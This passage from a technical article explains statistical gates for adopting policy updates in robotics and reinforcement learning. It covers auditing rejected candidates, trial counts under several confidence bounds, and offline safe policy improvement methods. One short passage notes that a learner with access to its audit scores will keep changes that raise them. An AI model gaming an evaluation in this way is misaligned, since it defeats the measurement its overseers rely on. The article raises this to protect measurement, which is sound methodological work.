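Forty audits are enough to show that this gate misses many beneficial updates, but too few to show whether it misses just over a third of them or nearly two-thirds. This range is slightly too wide because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of rejected candidates, while the sample covers a quarter of them. Correcting for that would shorten the range by about an eighth. The calculation also treats the 36 beneficial adoptions as known, so the auditor has to check the adopted updates by the same standard.

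The planted improvements implied only 15 misses, below the low end of the range. An auditor with both results would suspect that the arm's natural improvements are harder to detect than the planted ones, but 20 planted improvements are too few to be sure.

The auditor may learn more from 40 audits by testing a larger share of some groups than others. Suppose the gate deferred 60 of the 160 candidates and rejected 100 outright. Improvements are probably more common among the deferred candidates, so the auditor tests 30 of those and 10 of the outright rejections. If 12 of the 30 and 1 of the 10 are beneficial, the estimate is 24 + 10 = 34 misses. The one beneficial update found among the outright rejections adds 10 to the estimate, so chance can change the total a lot when a large group is sampled thinly. Skipping that group would be worse, because its misses would then count as zero.

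### When the audit itself makes mistakes

So far the audit has labelled every candidate correctly. Suppose instead that only 8 of the 160 rejected updates are beneficial, and that the auditor tests all 160 with an imperfect test. Its *sensitivity*, the share of beneficial updates that it flags, is 80%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of other updates that it flags by mistake, is 5%. On average the test will flag

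0.80 × 8 + 0.05 × 152 = 6.4 + 7.6 = 14 updates.

The raw count is 75% too high, even though the test is fairly accurate. Non-beneficial updates outnumber beneficial ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they estimate how common a rare disease is from an imperfect test, and they correct for it with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

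true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here the flagged share is 14/160, or 8.75%, so the true share is

(0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%,

and 5% of 160 is 8. With 36 beneficial adoptions, the correction lowers the miss rate from 14/50, or 28%, to 8/44, or 18%.

The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which of the 14 flagged updates are real improvements. When improvements are rare, the result also depends heavily on the assumed error rates. The same 14 flags would imply fewer than two missed improvements if the false-positive rate were 8%, but about twelve if it were 3%. If the flagged share falls below the false-positive rate by chance, the formula gives a negative number, which the auditor should report as zero.

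When improvements are common, correcting for test errors changes the estimate less but adds more uncertainty. Suppose the same imperfect test produced the 10 flags in the 40 sampled candidates. The corrected share is 27%, or about 43 missed improvements, which gives a miss rate of 54%, almost the same as before. But the range for the miss rate widens from 36–65% to 31–68%, even if we treat the two error rates as exactly known.

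An auditor can estimate those rates by putting planted candidates through the audit, using improvements of known size to measure sensitivity and exact copies of the incumbent to measure false positives. Both rates depend on the candidate's true gain. A test that simply compares the measured gain with the contract's minimum will flag only about half of the gains that just reach it, even if it flags 80% of gains well above it. Copies of the incumbent also understate the false positive rate for candidates that fall just short of the minimum. If the contract requires five points, the audit will wrongly flag a candidate with a true gain of four far more often than a copy with a gain of zero.

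### Keeping the results from the learner and the gate

ZayxShawn used the audit problems only for measurement, and Ma and Wu kept their audit labels out of training and selection. If a learner has access to its audit scores, it will keep whatever changes happen to raise them, and the audit becomes another development set.

This matters even if nobody cheats. If 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and an audit measures each gain with a standard error of three points, the highest measured gain will be about 5.6 points on average, purely by luck.

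Feeding the audit's results back into the gate causes a different problem. If the gate then accepts all 14 updates that the imperfect audit flagged, it will adopt six or seven real improvements along with seven or eight updates that break the contract. The audit has become a second, more lenient gate, and the original gate's significance level no longer applies to the two combined. There is also no independent measure left to show how bad the combination is.

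The owner of the system will still want to act on what the audit found. At the end of a fixed period, the auditor can report the overall miss rate, without individual labels, to the people who set the gate's thresholds, and then use new cases for the next period. An overall rate leaks much less information than 160 labels, but engineers who keep adjusting a gate until its miss rate looks good on one bank of cases will still have fitted the gate to that bank.

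### Cost and danger

An audit uses trials that the gate could have used. At 1,000 attempts for each candidate and 1,000 for its incumbent, 40 audits take 80,000 grasps, or about eight weeks for an arm running nonstop at one grasp a minute. The same grasps would give the gate 400 more in each of the 200 rounds, which would prevent some of the misses that the audit is meant to count. This is a good reason to audit occasionally and to report the audit's trials separately from the gate's. The auditor can save some trials by testing several candidates against one set of incumbent results, but then any chance error in the incumbent's score shifts all their labels in the same direction.

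Live trials can also do harm. In the sampled audit, 30 of the 40 candidates were not beneficial. If those 30 lower the success rate by three percentage points on average, giving each 1,000 live attempts will cause about 900 extra failures. A parcel warehouse might tolerate that, but a hospital could not justify 900 extra misdiagnoses to estimate a miss rate. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, argues more generally that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and harder to carry out.

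Live trials are least suited to assessing the risk of rare accidents. If a candidate completes 1,000 live attempts without an accident, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 0.3%. The trial therefore exposes people to danger without establishing that the candidate is safe. Live trials are unacceptable when a single failure could cause serious, irreversible harm, especially if the gate rejected the candidate because the evidence pointed to such harm.

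For those candidates the auditor can use stored cases, a simulator, shadow running or logs. If none of these is informative, the auditor can only leave the candidates out and report a range. Suppose 20 of the 160 rejected candidates are too dangerous to try. The auditor tests 35 of the other 140 and finds 10 beneficial, which implies 40 misses among the 140. The 20 untested candidates could add between 0 and 20 more, so the miss rate lies between 40/76 and 60/96, or 53% and 63%, before allowing for sampling error. If the contract forbids the dangerous behaviour and tests in an isolated environment confirm that the 20 candidates show it, they are correct refusals and the estimate returns to 53%.

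## How much evidence a gate needs before it can accept

Some gates miss beneficial updates because they run too few trials to accept any update. Suppose an update teaches the robot arm a new grasp and doesn't change its behaviour on two old grasps. The contract allows a loss of up to five percentage points on each old grasp, so the update meets that requirement. But a gate with a valid statistical rule can still be unable to accept the update after running 4,000 paired trials on each old grasp and finding no difference between the two policies in any of them.

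Ma and Wu identify this failure and work out how many trials a gate needs to avoid it. They use paired comparisons, in which the candidate and a reference policy each attempt the task from the same starting position. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, let

X = candidate's result − reference policy's result.

X is 1 if only the candidate succeeds (a win), −1 if only the reference succeeds (a loss) and 0 if both do equally well. Its average over all possible starting positions is the true gain, g. Each old task has a *retention tolerance*, ε, and the contract requires g ≥ −ε. Because g cannot be observed, the gate accepts only if L, a lower confidence bound on the gain, is at least −ε.

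When an update changes nothing, every X is 0, so the measured gain is 0 and L equals minus the allowance for noise. The gate cannot accept until it has run enough pairs to bring that allowance down to ε.

### Three ways to calculate the allowance

The size of the allowance depends partly on how much error the gate is allowed. Ma and Wu fix a total error budget δ for all attempts and give attempt t the share α = 6δ/(π²t²), because these shares add up to δ over infinitely many attempts. With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets about 3.04%. The gate then divides α among its m comparisons, which here are one for the new grasp and one for each of the two old grasps.

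*Hoeffding's inequality* uses only the range of the outcomes. For values between −1 and 1, the average of n independent pairs misses the true gain by r or more in a given direction with probability at most exp(−nr²/2). With two directions and m comparisons, the total probability of a miss is at most 2m·exp(−nr²/2). Setting this equal to α and solving for r gives the allowance

r = √(2 ln(2m/α) / n),

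which is no larger than ε when

n ≥ 2 ln(2m/α) / ε².

For three comparisons, a first attempt and a tolerance of 0.05, the right side is 2 × 5.2852 / 0.0025, or just over 4,228, so the gate needs 4,229 pairs per comparison. Each pair takes two *episodes*, or complete attempts at the task, so the three comparisons take 25,374 episodes. An arm that makes one grasp a minute would need more than 17 days. Ma and Wu's largest budget was 20,000 episodes. They describe the requirement as a limitation of this rule. Other rules need far less evidence, because Hoeffding's allowance is the same whether the two policies always agree or never do.

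The *paired-binomial* rule counts wins and losses separately. Let p₊ be the true share of pairs that the candidate wins and p₋ the share it loses, so that g = p₊ − p₋. The Clopper–Pearson method, which gave the interval for the sampled audit, supplies a lower bound ℓ₊ on the first share and an upper bound u₋ on the second. The lower bound on the gain is then

L = ℓ₊ − u₋.

If the policies never disagree, ℓ₊ is zero and only u₋ matters. A candidate that truly loses a share p of pairs would get through n pairs without a loss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to β, the error allowance for a single bound, so u₋ = 1 − β^(1/n). This is no larger than ε when (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β, or

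n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

Ma and Wu calculate four bounds per comparison, upper and lower bounds for both wins and losses, so β = α/(4m), or about 0.00253. Each comparison needs 5.978 / 0.0513 pairs, which rounds up to 117. All three comparisons together take 702 episodes, less than 12 hours of grasping.

Two of the four bounds are needed only to certify rejections. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses the same paired difference to decide how much a team of robots must communicate, but divides its error between only two bounds per comparison. Using two bounds here would reduce the number of pairs needed from 117 to 104, but the gate could no longer distinguish a rejection from a deferral.

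The *empirical Bernstein* rule takes its allowance partly from the variance in the sample. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version for scores between 0 and 1. Ma and Wu rescale it to the range from −1 to 1, which gives

r = √(2s² ln(4m/α) / n) + 14 ln(4m/α) / (3(n − 1)),

where s² is the sample variance of X. If every X is zero, the first term vanishes. The second shrinks in proportion to n, whereas Hoeffding's allowance shrinks only in proportion to √n. Setting the second term equal to ε gives

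n ≥ 1 + 14 ln(4m/α) / (3ε),

or 559 pairs in the same example. Part of the cost comes from using one sample to estimate both the gain and its variance. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the proof has to split the permitted error between the two estimates.

| Rule | Pairs needed when no pair disagrees | Example (m = 3, t = 1, δ = ε = 0.05) | Total episodes |
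|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2 ln(2m/α) / ε² | 4,229 | 25,374 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1 + 14 ln(4m/α) / (3ε) | 559 | 3,354 |
| Paired binomial | ln β / ln(1 − ε), with β = α/(4m) | 117 | 702 |

Wu and Seldin (2022) found a similar ranking of the last two rules in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*. They compared several bounds on samples of 100 simulated outcomes, each −1, 0 or 1. A bound that separates wins from losses, much as the paired-binomial rule does, was the tightest or close to it throughout. Empirical Bernstein was looser than the alternatives over most of the range.

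### When the policies often disagree

The figure of 117 assumes that the candidate never loses a pair. With one loss and no wins, the paired-binomial rule requires 161 pairs. A candidate whose true win and loss rates are both 1% is as good as the reference, but it has only about a 31% chance of completing 117 pairs without a loss.

Two runs of the same language model may not agree perfectly. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an eight-billion-parameter model twice with the same command on 25,282 benchmark questions. Even with random sampling turned off, tiny rounding differences changed the score on 1.3% of questions. If those changes split evenly between wins and losses, a gate that compared the model with itself on 117 questions would record no losses only about 46% of the time. A compressed version of the model disagreed with the original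 on 8.7% of questions, although their overall accuracies differed by less than a tenth of a point.

Now suppose that retraining changes how the arm approaches an old grasp. The new policy succeeds where the old one failed at 10% of starting positions, and fails where the old one succeeded at another 10%. Average performance is the same, but the policies disagree on 20% of pairs. Kübler and colleagues show that when two systems are equally good, the variance of X equals the share of pairs on which they disagree, here 0.2. With 117 pairs, the measured gain has a standard deviation of √(0.2/117), or about four points, which is most of the five-point tolerance even before the gate subtracts any allowance.

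The table shows approximately how many pairs an equally good candidate needs for an 80% chance of passing one such comparison, with the same error allowance as before. The 80% figure does not apply to the first row, where the result is certain.

| Pairs that disagree | Paired binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 559 | 4,229 |
| 5% | 500 | 1,200 | 4,700 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 2,500 | 5,300 |

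The paired-binomial rule needs one thirty-sixth as many pairs as Hoeffding's when the policies always agree, but about a third as many when they disagree 20% of the time. Wu and Seldin note more generally that no bound can achieve the fast improvement that comes with low variance if outcomes are mostly −1 and 1 and average out to zero. Ma and Wu acknowledge that their simulation favours agreement, because one of its candidates changes only the settings for the new task. They expect large policies that share parameters among tasks to disagree far more often.

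The paired-binomial rule needs some of the 1,700 pairs only because it assumes the lowest plausible win rate and the highest plausible loss rate, which are unlikely to occur together. A test that bounds the difference directly would need about 930 pairs at the same error level, but the usual tests of this kind rely on approximations that can fail in small samples. The same trade-off appears in tests of whether two paired success rates differ. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional test has considerably less power than some approximate ones.

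Medical researchers plan for disagreement when they test whether a new procedure is *non-inferior*, meaning no worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which each stroke patient receives one ward round by video and one in person on the same day. The planners assumed that each round would lead to a correct assessment 80% of the time and that the two would disagree for 20% of patients. With a five-point margin, a 5% significance level and 80% power, they needed 507 patients. If the two rounds had always agreed, the zero-loss calculation would have required only 59. In simulations where the two rounds' outcomes were unrelated, and so disagreed for about 32% of patients, 507 patients gave a power of only 63%.

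Pairing still helps when disagreements are fairly common. Kübler and colleagues give the example of two models with 50% accuracy that disagree on 10% of questions. Treating their scores as independent would overstate the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2, so an unpaired test would need about five times as many questions as a paired one.

An engineer can also save trials by dropping cases on which the policies are unlikely to disagree. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining questions contained 2,116 of the model's 2,472 disagreements with a compressed version. Dropping cases is less attractive for a gate that protects old skills, because the model reliably gets many of the dropped cases right and the gate should catch new failures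 on them.

### Proving a gain

Showing that an old task is no worse than before is usually easier than showing that a new task has improved by a margin. For the new grasp, the contract requires a gain of at least η, here five points, and the gate accepts only if L ≥ η. The number of pairs needed depends on the distance between the true gain and the threshold. An unchanged old grasp is five points above its threshold of −5, while a new grasp that improves by exactly five points is exactly at its threshold. That new grasp meets the contract, but in Hengelbrock and colleagues' simulations, a true difference exactly at the margin passed only about 5% of the time, the significance level.

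A candidate that gains ten points is also five points above its threshold, but it still needs more pairs than an unchanged old grasp. It cannot gain ten points without getting different results on at least 10% of pairs, and those differences add noise. The approximate requirements for an 80% chance of passing under the paired-binomial rule are:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
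| Old grasp, unchanged | 0% | 0% | 117 |
| New grasp, 10-point gain | 10% | 0% | 600 |
| New grasp, 10-point gain | 15% | 5% | 1,600 |
| New grasp, 6-point gain | 6% | 0% | 8,000 |

The gate needs so many pairs to accept the 6-point gain because the gain exceeds the threshold by only one point. An engineer who wants to accept such gains could lower the threshold, if smaller gains are worth adopting.

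It also makes sense to run more trials on the new task than on the old ones. Ma and Wu divide their trials equally in the simulation, but their method lets the engineer choose a different number of pairs for each comparison in advance. Running 600 pairs on the new grasp and 117 on each of the two old ones takes 1,668 episodes, whereas running 600 on each of the three takes 3,600. The smaller allocation leaves no margin for disagreement between the policies on an old grasp, so it suits updates that should not change old behaviour.

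Most robot experiments are much smaller than this. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies on real robots, estimates that detecting a five-point difference between two policies with 80% power takes 600 to 1,500 pairs, even for a single test at the ordinary 5% level, and puts the usual number of trials at 10 to 20. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, found that papers reporting a trial count most often ran ten per task or condition. One unusually careful group ran 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation.

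With ten pairs and no disagreements, the paired-binomial rule in the arm example can rule out only losses above 45 points. Fifty pairs reduce this to 11 points, and 200 pairs reduce it to 3, which would be enough for a five-point tolerance. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an inconclusive difference does not establish equivalence. This applies when engineers report, as they sometimes do, that two policies showed no significant difference after a few trials.

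A gate needs fewer pairs if each pair is more informative. Wu and colleagues' gate accepted a change to an image classifier that measured 5.5 points better over 30 pairs of training runs, with each run scored on a whole test set instead of a single image. But if a difference could lie anywhere from −100 to 100 points, Hoeffding's allowance for 30 pairs would be at least 39 points at their 10% error level. The acceptance must therefore depend on assuming a much narrower range, and the guarantee fails if real differences can fall outside it.

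### More tasks and smaller tolerances

The next table shows how many pairs each comparison needs as the contract becomes stricter, again for updates that change nothing on old tasks.

| Contract | Paired binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks, first attempt, 5-point tolerance | 117 | 559 | 4,229 |
| 3 tasks, first attempt, 1-point tolerance | 595 | 2,791 | 105,704 |
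| 10 tasks, eighth attempt, 5-point tolerance | 222 | 1,060 | 8,519 |

Reducing the tolerance from five points to one multiplies the first two requirements by about five and Hoeffding's by 25, because his formula divides by ε². A contract that tolerates almost no loss can therefore make the gate reject or defer every update unless the owner runs many more trials.

The number of tasks, m, and the attempt number, t, have a smaller effect on how many pairs each comparison needs, because they appear only inside logarithms. Going from three tasks on the first attempt to ten on the eighth slightly less than doubles the paired-binomial requirement per task. But every task needs its own pairs, so the total rises more than sixfold, from 702 to 4,440 episodes. Under Hoeffding's rule, the larger case needs 170,380 episodes, or almost four months for an arm that makes one grasp a minute.

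A fixed budget can therefore become too small as a system learns. In Ma and Wu's simulation, every adopted update adds an old task for the gate to protect. Suppose the gate is limited to 2,000 episodes per attempt and adopts the first three updates. The fourth attempt has six comparisons, so the budget allows 166 pairs for each, but the paired-binomial rule needs 185 even if nothing has changed on the old tasks. Later attempts need still more. This gate can adopt at most three of the eight updates in a run, however good the others are.

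Ma and Wu slow this growth by limiting how many old tasks the gate protects at once, although a task loses its protection when it is removed from that set. They also note that a gate could skip the trials if engineers can prove from the system's structure that an update cannot affect old behaviour. For the arm, this might apply if each grasp had its own controller and the update changed only one of them.

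### What the calculations assume

All these numbers hold only if the pairs are independent draws from the same set of starting conditions. The two episodes within a pair can and should share a starting position, but one pair must not affect the next. Suppose the arm works through 13 bins of nine objects without a reset, and an early mistake in a bin spoils the remaining attempts in that bin. The engineer records 117 pairs, but in the worst case they contain only 13 independent results. With no disagreements, 13 results rule out only losses above 37 points, so counting them as 117 would greatly overstate the evidence for accepting the update.

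*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots that work without resets, recommends treating each run as one observation or accounting for the dependence within runs. It warns that accounting for dependence can be unreliable with few runs. *Physical AI* adds that an episode of 1,000 steps counts as one trial, and that trials can also be related because they share equipment or a human operator.

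The policies and the scoring must also stay fixed during the test. If the candidate keeps learning during the test, the early pairs describe a policy that no longer exists. The guarantee also doesn't cover tasks that the contract leaves out, or conditions that change after the test.

The engineer must also choose the number of pairs in advance. Suppose the arm completes 117 pairs on an old grasp with one loss and no wins. A test planned with 161 pairs would have tolerated that loss, but running another 44 now would invalidate the original error calculation. That calculation covers one chance to pass, and adding trials only when the first result disappoints gives a bad candidate a second. Under Ma and Wu's rule, a retry counts as a second attempt and needs at least 144 fresh pairs per comparison. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) also warns against extending a fixed-size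 test and proposes a sequential one, which lets the engineer decide whether to continue as results arrive.

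## Gates that judge a new policy from logged data

Some gates have to decide before anyone runs the candidate. A hospital can't try a new treatment rule on patients just to find out whether to adopt it, and a company may not want to show thousands of customers an untested choice of advertisements. Both have a log of what the incumbent did in each case and how the case turned out. *Safe policy improvement* works from such logs in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards. A new policy replaces the old one only if data gathered under the old one show, with high confidence, that the new one is better, or at least not much worse. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives the requirement as

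Pr(V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ) > 1 − δ,

where V is a policy's expected total reward, ζ is the loss the user will accept and δ is the permitted probability of error. Like a significance level, this requirement does not limit false rejections.

### From a log to a verdict

High Confidence Policy Improvement, the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues, is still the benchmark for newer gates of this kind. It works in five steps:

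1. It puts a fifth of the recorded runs into a search set and the rest into a test set.
2. It uses the search set to choose one candidate. Among the policies that it predicts will pass the test, it takes the one with the highest estimated performance. If it predicts that none will pass, it takes the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
3. It multiplies the reward of each run in the test set by an importance weight, w = ∏ π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), where π is a policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. The average of the weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance if the incumbent sometimes takes every action that the candidate would take.
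4. It computes a lower confidence bound on that average.
5. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the user's floor, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

Only one candidate reaches the test, because testing two on the same data could double the chance of wrongly passing one. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), which uses the same definitions, points out that calling a policy safe describes what the data let us believe, not the policy itself. Failing the test likewise shows only that the data did not justify calling the policy safe.

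### How a few large weights reject a good policy

Suppose the robot arm can grasp an object from above or from the side. The incumbent chooses at random, grasping from above 95% of the time and from the side 5%. It succeeds on 60% of grasps from above and 80% from the side, or 61% overall. The candidate always grasps from the side, so its true success rate is 80%, a gain of 19 points. The floor is the incumbent's 61%.

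The log holds 500 grasps, and 400 of them form the test set. About 380 of these are from above. The candidate would never have made them, so their weight is zero. The other 20 have a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. If 16 of the 20 succeed, the estimate is

(16 × 20) / 400 = 0.80,

which is exactly right. But the estimate is an average of 384 zeros and 16 twenties. These values have a standard deviation of 3.92, so the standard error is 3.92/√400, or about 20 points. A t-test at the 5% level subtracts 1.65 standard errors, which puts the lower bound at 48%. This is 13 points below the floor, so the method returns "No Solution Found" and the arm loses a 19-point gain.

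To pass, the candidate needs at least 20 successful side grasps in the test set, which would make its estimated success rate 100%. It gets that many about 18% of the time. The weighted results have 96 times the variance of results from direct trials, so the log must contain 96 times as many grasps to give an equally precise estimate. The candidate would need a test set of about 2,600 grasps to have an 80% chance of passing.

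Longer tasks make this much worse because the weights multiply. If a task requires three such choices, the incumbent makes all three in only one run in 8,000, and that run has a weight of 8,000. A log of 400 runs will probably contain no such run, in which case the estimate will be zero. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, cite a result that importance-sampling methods need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the incumbent never takes an action that the candidate relies on, importance sampling underestimates the candidate, which again makes the gate more likely to reject it.

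The choice of lower bound also matters. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) explains that weighted rewards often have a heavy upper tail, with many small values and a few very large ones, which makes confidence intervals hard to estimate. Thomas and colleagues' strictest bound reduces this problem by capping large values, but the capping also lowers the estimate. On the arm's log this bound is below zero whatever the cap. Their t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. In their simulations with a heavy-tailed distribution, its error rate stayed below the permitted 5% until the samples were large, so it too was stricter than necessary. The error rate of a bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate the distribution of the average, stayed close to 5%, though for some distributions it can exceed the permitted level. On Mountain Car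 the bootstrap bound supported improvements from as few as 50 runs.

In the full experiments, no version returned a bad policy more than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car, and none returned a bad policy on the other two problems. These low error rates suggest that the gates could have accepted more policies and still stayed below 5%, although the rates also depend on how many bad candidates the search proposed.

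Engineers can also improve the log by having the incumbent take the candidate's preferred action more often. If the incumbent had gone from the side on 25% of grasps, the weight would have been 4 instead of 20. The same 80% estimate from 400 grasps would have had a lower bound of 67%, above the incumbent's success rate, which would then have been 65%. Thomas and colleagues saw a related benefit when they ran their method repeatedly, adopting intermediate policies and logging their actions and results. With 200 Mountain Car runs, one large step reached about 0.6 on a performance scale from 0 to 1, while repeated smaller steps reached 0.7 to 0.86. Each adopted policy took better actions more often, which made later candidates easier to verify. A false rejection can therefore also leave the next candidate without the data it needs to pass.

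### Dividing the log between search and test

A larger test set gives a tighter bound, but the test can only evaluate the candidate that the search proposes. In the arm example, the search set has 100 grasps, about five from the side. With exactly five, there is a 26% chance that three or fewer succeed, which would make the side approach look no better than the approach from above. The search may then propose a useless candidate, which the test will correctly reject, so the missed improvement won't be counted as a false rejection.

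An even split would give the search 12 or 13 side grasps. But the test set would shrink to 250 grasps, and with the same 80% estimate, the lower bound would fall from 48% to 39%.

Thomas and colleagues found that a search with little data tends to overfit, choosing a policy that is predicted to pass easily but then fails. They therefore search only among mixtures of a new policy and the incumbent. They set how far a mixture may move from the incumbent by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the search set and checks on the rest. On Mountain Car, the strictest bound then needed 400 runs for an improvement instead of 900. However, the best policy may lie outside the range of permitted mixtures.

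### Tests that reject fewer good policies

In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) try to find improvements that the 2015 method misses. They study *threshold policies*, which treat everyone whose score is at or above a cutoff, so each candidate is a different cutoff. They keep the 20/80 split but change the estimate, the comparison and the number of candidates.

Their *doubly robust* estimate starts from a prediction of each outcome and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. In the arm example, suppose a model fitted to other data correctly predicts that side grasps succeed 80% of the time. Each successful side grasp adds a correction of 20 × 0.2 = 4, and each failed one subtracts 20 × 0.8 = 16. The estimate is still 80%, but the standard deviation falls from 3.92 to 1.79 and the lower bound rises from 48% to 65%. The gate would now accept the candidate on the same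 400 grasps. A poor prediction would help less but would not bias the estimate, as long as the incumbent's probabilities are known.

Cho and colleagues also test the difference between the candidate and the incumbent. Thomas and colleagues instead set the floor at an estimate of the incumbent's performance and treat it as exact. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar rule for a driving policy, adopting a candidate when the lower bound on its performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The gate rejects good candidates if that estimate is too high by chance, and can accept bad ones if it is too low.

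A single cutoff chosen from a fifth of the data is often a poor one. CSPI-MT starts with the cutoff that seems most likely to pass, then adds others with larger estimated gains as long as all of them still seem likely to pass. It tests them together, with bounds adjusted to keep the chance of any false acceptance within the limit. Neighbouring cutoffs lead to mostly the same people being treated, so the errors in their estimates are correlated, and the adjustment accounts for this.

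The experiments used two simulations in which some cutoffs were better than the incumbent, and data resampled from a French trial of job-search counselling with 33,797 participants, where the score was age. With 5% error permitted, the new tests passed a cutoff more than twice as often as the t-test version of High Confidence Policy Improvement in both simulations, and 50% more often on the French data, whether they tested one cutoff or several. The version with a strict finite-sample bound never passed a cutoff, even though at least half of those available were improvements. In a third simulation, where no cutoff could beat the incumbent, adopting the cutoff with the highest estimate was wrong more than 80% of the time, while all the tests stayed within their permitted error rates.

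These ratios don't give the miss rate, because a doubling could take the pass rate from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The strict rival was also weaker than the original. Cho and colleagues replaced Thomas and colleagues' capped bound with plain Hoeffding, which on the French data gives an allowance of

5.6 × √(2 ln 20 / 20,000) = 0.097.

A cutoff therefore had to raise the measured re-employment rate of the whole population by more than 9.7 percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from changing who gets which counselling. The comparison with the t-test is fairer, though the new tests' guarantee holds only as samples become large.

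Sawarni and colleagues instead make the candidate easier to test. Their learner finds the policies that perform almost as well as the best one and abstains wherever those policies' decisions conflict. The incumbent decides those cases, so the candidate departs from it only where the data are fairly clear. A small bonus for abstaining controls how often the learner abstains. They try five bonuses in order, from 0 to 0.2, and adopt the first candidate that passes. Because five candidates share the 5% error allowance, each bound subtracts 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.64.

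They compared this method with the t-test and finite-sample versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement, and with a simpler rule that tests only the policy with the highest estimated reward. They simulated datasets of 200 to 5,000 records, varying the noise and the incumbent's distance from the best possible policy. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, their method returned a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 records or more, it found an improvement more often than the other methods and had the largest average gain among accepted policies. With 500 or fewer, the simpler rule did better.

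Sawarni and colleagues describe these rankings but don't give percentages for each method. They call their mistake rates "competitive", so the advantage over both older versions is in power. They report 100 repetitions per setting in one place and 500 in another. With 100 repetitions, a true mistake rate of 5% could easily be measured as anything from 1% to 9%, so small differences between the methods' mistake rates could be due to chance.

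### Building caution into the update

Abstention reduces the size of the change, but the result must still pass a pass-or-fail test. Laroche and colleagues' *baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB) has no such test. It counts how often each action appears in the log for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the incumbent's probability for that action. It gives the rest to whichever well-recorded action looks best. Suppose the incumbent picks up a mug by the rim 60% of the time, by the handle 30% and by the base 10%, and the log has too few base grasps. The new policy keeps the base at 10% and gives the other 90% to the rim or the handle, whichever looks better.

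Choosing the threshold is difficult. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier formula for how often every action must appear in every situation before an ordinary learner is safe. For one of their test problems, a five-by-five grid with four possible moves, the formula requires about 8.2 million records of each move in each square. This assumes their discount factor of 0.95, an error rate of 5% and a permitted loss of a tenth of the maximum value. With a threshold that high, SPIBB would copy the incumbent almost everywhere, so they tune the threshold instead. The evidence that practical values are safe comes mainly from experiments.

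In those experiments, they generated 100,000 random datasets per setting and measured both average performance and performance in the worst 1% of runs. They report that SPIBB did better than existing methods on both. The best setting they found for High Confidence Policy Improvement was δ = 0.9, which permits a 90% chance of a bad policy, presumably because stricter settings rejected too many good ones. A variant of SPIBB can also reduce the probability of taking a poorly recorded action that looks bad. It has no theoretical guarantee, but it was even safer in the experiments and usually performed better.

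SPIBB avoids the multiplied weights, and the bound on its loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. However, it has to count similar situations, which can only be done approximately with neural networks. It also needs to know the incumbent's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where those probabilities are unknown. It also describes Soft-SPIBB, which restricts the new policy less and has a looser guarantee, but safely found better policies in tests. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* extends this work by using known structure in the environment to reduce the amount of data needed.

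The *robust baseline regret* method compares policies under every model of the world that is compatible with the log. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) describes a standard test that requires the candidate's worst case to match the incumbent's best case. If the models put the incumbent's success rate anywhere between 50% and 70%, an exact copy of the incumbent would fail this test, because its worst case is 50% and the incumbent's best case is 70%. The robust method compares the two policies within each model and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain. A candidate that is five points better in every model has a guaranteed gain of five points, even though its range of 55% to 75% overlaps the incumbent's. As with paired trials, uncertainty that affects both policies equally cancels out. If no policy has a positive worst-case gain, the method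 can keep the incumbent, whose gain over itself is zero.

Finding the exact solution is computationally intractable for large problems. An approximate version needs a separate safety test to keep its guarantee, and Laroche and colleagues say that this test consistently failed in their experiments. The tests for two other robust methods also always failed, so Laroche and colleagues reported the performance of those methods' policies without applying the tests. If the tests had been applied, the incumbent policy would have stayed in place in every run.

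### Lost learning without a rejection

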